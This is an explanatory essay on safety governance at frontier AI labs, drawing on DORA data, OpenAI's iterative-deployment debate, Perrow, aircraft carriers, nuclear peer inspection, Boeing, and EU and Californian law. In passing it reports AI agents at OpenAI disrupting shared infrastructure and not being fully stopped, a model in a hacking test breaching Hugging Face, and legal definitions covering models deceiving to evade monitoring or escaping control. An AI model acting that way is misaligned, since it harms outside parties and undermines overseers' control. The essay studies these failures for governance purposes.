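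This is good evidence against sending a lab's routine code changes to a committee, but much weaker evidence against a release gate for a new model. DORA's failure rate counts problems that a company notices in its own service, such as an outage, so it would miss a model that runs perfectly while helping a stranger plan an attack. A lab also can't divide a new model into ten-line changes. Riskier systems may be more likely to need outside approval, which would make approval look less useful than it is.

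### What changed when AI began writing the code

DORA's latest survey report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, September 2025), draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It concludes that AI works mainly as an "amplifier," which helps well-run organizations and makes the problems of badly run ones worse. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that there will be no 2026 edition.

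The survey also found that speed and stability had begun to move in different directions. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI use went with an estimated 1.5% fall in work delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026*. A year later, AI was helping teams deliver more, but its use still went with lower stability. DORA's head, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

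Those results are already old, since 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never used an AI agent. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 by September, according to company figures that Coelho quotes. With that much growth, a team can become more careful with each change and still cause more failures in total. If, for illustration, 1% of changes caused a problem, the number of problems would rise from 25 a day to 300. To get back to 25, the company would have to cut the failure rate to about 0.08%.

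Companies can respond by getting better at detecting and undoing mistakes. Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). This is a strong example of the DORA approach, which suits a music service because the old version is usually safe to restore.

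### OpenAI's case for learning from releases

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment is similar. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, which people could do little to prepare for except practice. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Releasing models in steps teaches the company about safety and gives the public time to adapt. OpenAI described the launch of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test, since people who expected a sudden jump saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

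A company can deploy iteratively without releasing everything to everyone. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It suggests testing these models in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools a model has created but not the model. It restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities in roughly this way.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected to how the company used its own history to support the argument. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In 2025 it described this as "outsized caution" that followed from expecting a sudden jump. (*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate.") Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that nobody had based the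 release on that expectation. He considered it an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one.

Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought OpenAI's post implied that people needed overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could slow a release, and "otherwise, just keep shipping" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI didn't go that far, since it also wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materializes. But Brundage identified a real weakness. Evidence from real use comes only after release, so a company that treats use as its best source of evidence will often have too little beforehand to justify a delay.

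David Robinson made the broader objection that trial and error makes ever larger failures inevitable. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted labs not to build much stronger models until they had developed a way to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay.

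That goes further than asking for more careful releases, and nobody knows how long the necessary science would take. Robinson thought the pressure to change would have to come from outside the companies.

### When trial and error works

The dispute depends mostly on what failures will be like. Trial and error works well when a failure is small, people notice it quickly and the company can reverse it. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's models would always be that small.

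A simple formula separates these conditions. The harm from a failure is roughly:

h × (d + r) + L

Here h is the harm done each day, d is the number of days before anyone notices, r is the number of days it takes to stop the failure, and L is the harm that no repair can undo.

Suppose a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day, and the company notices it after two days and fixes it in one. The total harm is 3 units. If the chance of such a flaw is 10%, the expected harm is 0.3, so a delay that costs the company the equivalent of 5 units isn't worthwhile. If nobody notices the flaw for 60 days, the expected harm rises to 6.1, and the delay is worthwhile if it would catch the flaw. The same is true if the company notices in two days but the flaw also causes 200 units of lasting harm, because the expected harm is then 20.3. Fast repair reduces the harm that accumulates before the fix, but not the lasting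 harm.

The labs' recent failures differ a lot on these points:

| Failure | How serious | How quickly the company understood it | Whether the company could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Minor for most users, possibly serious for some | Within days | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Offensive and very public | Within about a day | Mostly, though many people had seen the posts |
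| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Serious for another company | Nine days after it began | Only partly |
| A dangerous ability in a model with public weights (hypothetical) | Possibly catastrophic | Perhaps never | No |

Robinson also worried about a worse failure than any the labs have had so far, and quoted Paul Christiano on the danger of irreversibly losing control of AI. If that happened, the labs could not apply what they learned to a later release.

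Better monitoring makes trial and error safer because it reduces d and r. OpenAI is improving its monitoring, but according to 华尔街见闻, Robinson described another failure, later than the Hugging Face incident, in which monitoring raised an alert and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. That was faster than OpenAI's response on July 19 but slower than its target of about an hour.

### Perrow's argument that some systems need two kinds of control

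Robinson thought AI companies should learn from nuclear plants. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers who have studied hazardous industries disagree about how much those people know.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was the best-known pessimist. He studied the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where about half of a reactor's core melted in March 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly ordinary, and the operators could not see how the faults were combining.

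*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) classifies systems by two properties that call for different kinds of control. In a system with complex interactions, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to intervene.

| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing: central or local control can work | Universities: local control |
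| **Tight coupling** | Dams: central control | Nuclear plants: central and local control at once |

A system with complex interactions needs local control, because the people closest to an odd event have the best chance of working out what it means and need freedom to improvise. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs central control too, because there is no time to discuss a response and everybody must follow a rehearsed plan. Perrow thought no organization could do both well, so he called serious accidents in systems with both features "normal," meaning that the system makes them inevitable even if they are rare. He recommended giving up nuclear power.

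A frontier lab has some of both properties. Its teams share infrastructure, so an agent in one team's experiment can take down a service used by everyone, as happened at OpenAI on July 4. Agents also act much faster than people can hold a meeting. But a lab can loosen the coupling more easily than a power plant. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut the reactor down, whereas an AI model can do nothing more once staff have stopped every copy. OpenAI at first failed to stop every copy in July. Pausing is therefore a much better safeguard for a lab than for a reactor, as long as the lab practices it.

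Perrow was also skeptical of adding more safeguards, because they make a system more complicated and can fail together. OpenAI says its layered defenses draw on aerospace and nuclear power. Suppose a lab has three layers, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of those actions get past all three. But if there is also a 2% chance that a fault, such as stolen administrator access, disables every layer at once, the figure rises 21-fold to about 2.1%, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

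### Who may stop work on an aircraft carrier

In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents. They spent time aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, where planes landed about a minute apart on a crowded deck among fuel and weapons. Much of the crew was young, and people moved to new posts every few years. By Perrow's reasoning, such a ship should have had serious accidents often.

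*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes an aircraft carrier crew that changed how it made decisions as conditions changed. In routine work, officers gave orders and sailors followed written procedures. When flight operations became intense, authority shifted to whoever knew most about the problem, sometimes a junior sailor. Anyone on deck who saw a danger could stop a landing without asking a superior, and would not be punished for a false alarm.

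Researchers often tell the story of a sailor who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck of the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. A loose tool can destroy a jet engine, so the crew sent airborne planes to bases on land while they searched for it. The next day his commanders praised him at a formal ceremony for admitting the mistake.

The carriers therefore let junior sailors halt a landing, but not decide to send a plane up. Frontier labs have often worked the other way around. A small team could start a project or push for a launch, while anyone who wanted to stop it had to persuade other people. A lab could copy the carriers without making its teams ask permission for each experiment, but it would have to let anyone pause a run they thought was dangerous and treat them well when the alarm turned out to be false.

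This reliability requires many people and a lot of training. A large carrier has more than 5,000 people aboard, many of whom check each other's work, and crews train for months before a deployment. It also took decades to achieve. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and cut annual losses to a few dozen by the 1990s through better ships, standard procedures and centralized training. The Navy learned partly from the losses of the 1950s, and Robinson thinks AI companies can no longer risk that kind of trial and error.

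The researchers behind the carrier studies chose organizations because of their good records, so they could not show that less reliable organizations lacked the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons, which looked like a success because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. He found a series of near misses that the military had often played down or failed to learn from, and concluded that the evidence fit Perrow better. Carriers also have no commercial competitors to fall behind when they stop to look for a tool.

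### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is a closer comparison in one respect, because private companies had to change how they worked after an accident frightened the public. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that the same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos urging it to give operators clearer instructions, but the instructions did not reach Three Mile Island in time. At OpenAI, early observations of its agents' behavior similarly failed to reach the people who needed them.

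The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. It collects reports of faults and circulates the lessons to every plant. Roughly every two years, it also sends a team of experienced staff, some borrowed from other companies, to each plant for about two weeks. They watch people work and give the plant a grade, which INPO shares with the industry's chief executives. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs.

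Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every nuclear company knew that another accident at any plant could close them all, so executives had good reason to press a careless colleague to improve. Frontier labs have some of the same incentive, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for the rest.

Peer pressure worked far better once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

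American nuclear plants became both safer and more productive. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power. By 2000 the figure was about 88%, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. This is some of the best evidence that safety and output can improve together. But the improvement took 20 years, and INPO was not the only cause. The regulator also tightened its rules, and companies had strong financial reasons to run plants better. The cleanup at Three Mile Island alone took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

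Even this system can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it run the plant for several weeks past the original inspection deadline. After the discovery, the plant had to stay closed for two years.

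AI labs would find it harder than power companies did to inspect each other. In 1979 most American power companies had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from one could study another's plant without helping a competitor. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things that OpenAI could use. Embedded evaluators from independent groups avoid that problem, but they lack INPO's influence over chief executives and the backing of a regulator that can close a lab. INPO also keeps its detailed findings confidential, which encourages companies to be honest with it but prevents the public from checking those findings.

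### Boeing and the loss of a careful culture

Boeing changed in the opposite direction. For much of the 20th century, engineers had great influence there, and many former employees thought this was why its aircraft were so good. In 1997 it merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, whose leaders paid closer attention to costs and the share price. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who designed its airliners. Harry Stonecipher, who had come from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, said in 2004 that changing the culture "was the intent," because he wanted Boeing to run like a business.

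In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model and decided to update its 737 quickly instead of designing a new plane. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Engineers made the software more powerful late in development, and some of the regulators assessing it didn't know. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

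Boeing had kept many of its formal checks. The Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and in a 2016 company survey 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. A release review can therefore remain in place while the people who run it become less able to refuse approval. The late software change also resembles the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, which was about whether a new version needed another review.

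The first MAX crash came 21 years after the merger, so for two decades the new culture seemed to managers to do little harm. Regulators then kept the plane out of service in the United States for 20 months, and Boeing's direct costs exceeded $20 billion. Rebuilding has been slow. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight, and the next month experts appointed by the regulator reported that managers and other employees still had very different views of Boeing's safety culture.

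The merger is probably only part of the explanation. Competition from Airbus would have pressured any management, and the older, engineer-led Boeing had also made fatal mistakes, including a rudder flaw that investigators blamed for two crashes in the 1990s. The case is still a warning for Anthropic, because a company whose founders care about safety can gradually lose that advantage, and its staff and customers may not be able to tell until something goes wrong.

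### What European and Californian law require

Nuclear companies listened to inspectors more closely once a regulator was willing to shut down plants, and governments have begun to put legal pressure on AI labs. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

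The code covers decision rights. A company must decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is adequate. It must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had to keep asking for chips. The code also asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture," for example by letting staff challenge decisions and not rewarding excessive risk-taking. The last measure is aimed at launch bonuses, though a regulator will find it hard to tell when a bonus is excessive.

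Companies that sign must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

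Until an incident is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident ends.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain how their internal governance ensures that staff follow it. The law covers risks from a lab's own use of its models, and developers must send the state summaries of those risks, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

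SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach met neither condition, since nobody was hurt and it began in a test of hacking ability. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI never designed the test to make models attack another company.

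Neither law would clearly have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May, before any outside harm had occurred. The duties on internal governance might have helped more, because a named person responsible for monitoring would have had reason to ask about odd behavior. OpenAI's new process for escalating such behavior partly serves the same purpose, but the breach gave the company a strong reason to create it.

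By late 2026 there was good evidence that the laws had changed what labs write down, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. There was much less evidence that they had changed a launch or brought an incident to light sooner. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after making the connection, well within both laws' deadlines, but Hugging Face had already made the breach public.

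The effect is hard to measure because incident reports to California are exempt from public records requests, and the state won't publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. The European Commission could not begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models until August 2026. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may produce evidence sooner, because lawyers can ask when staff learned of each alleged incident and whom they told.
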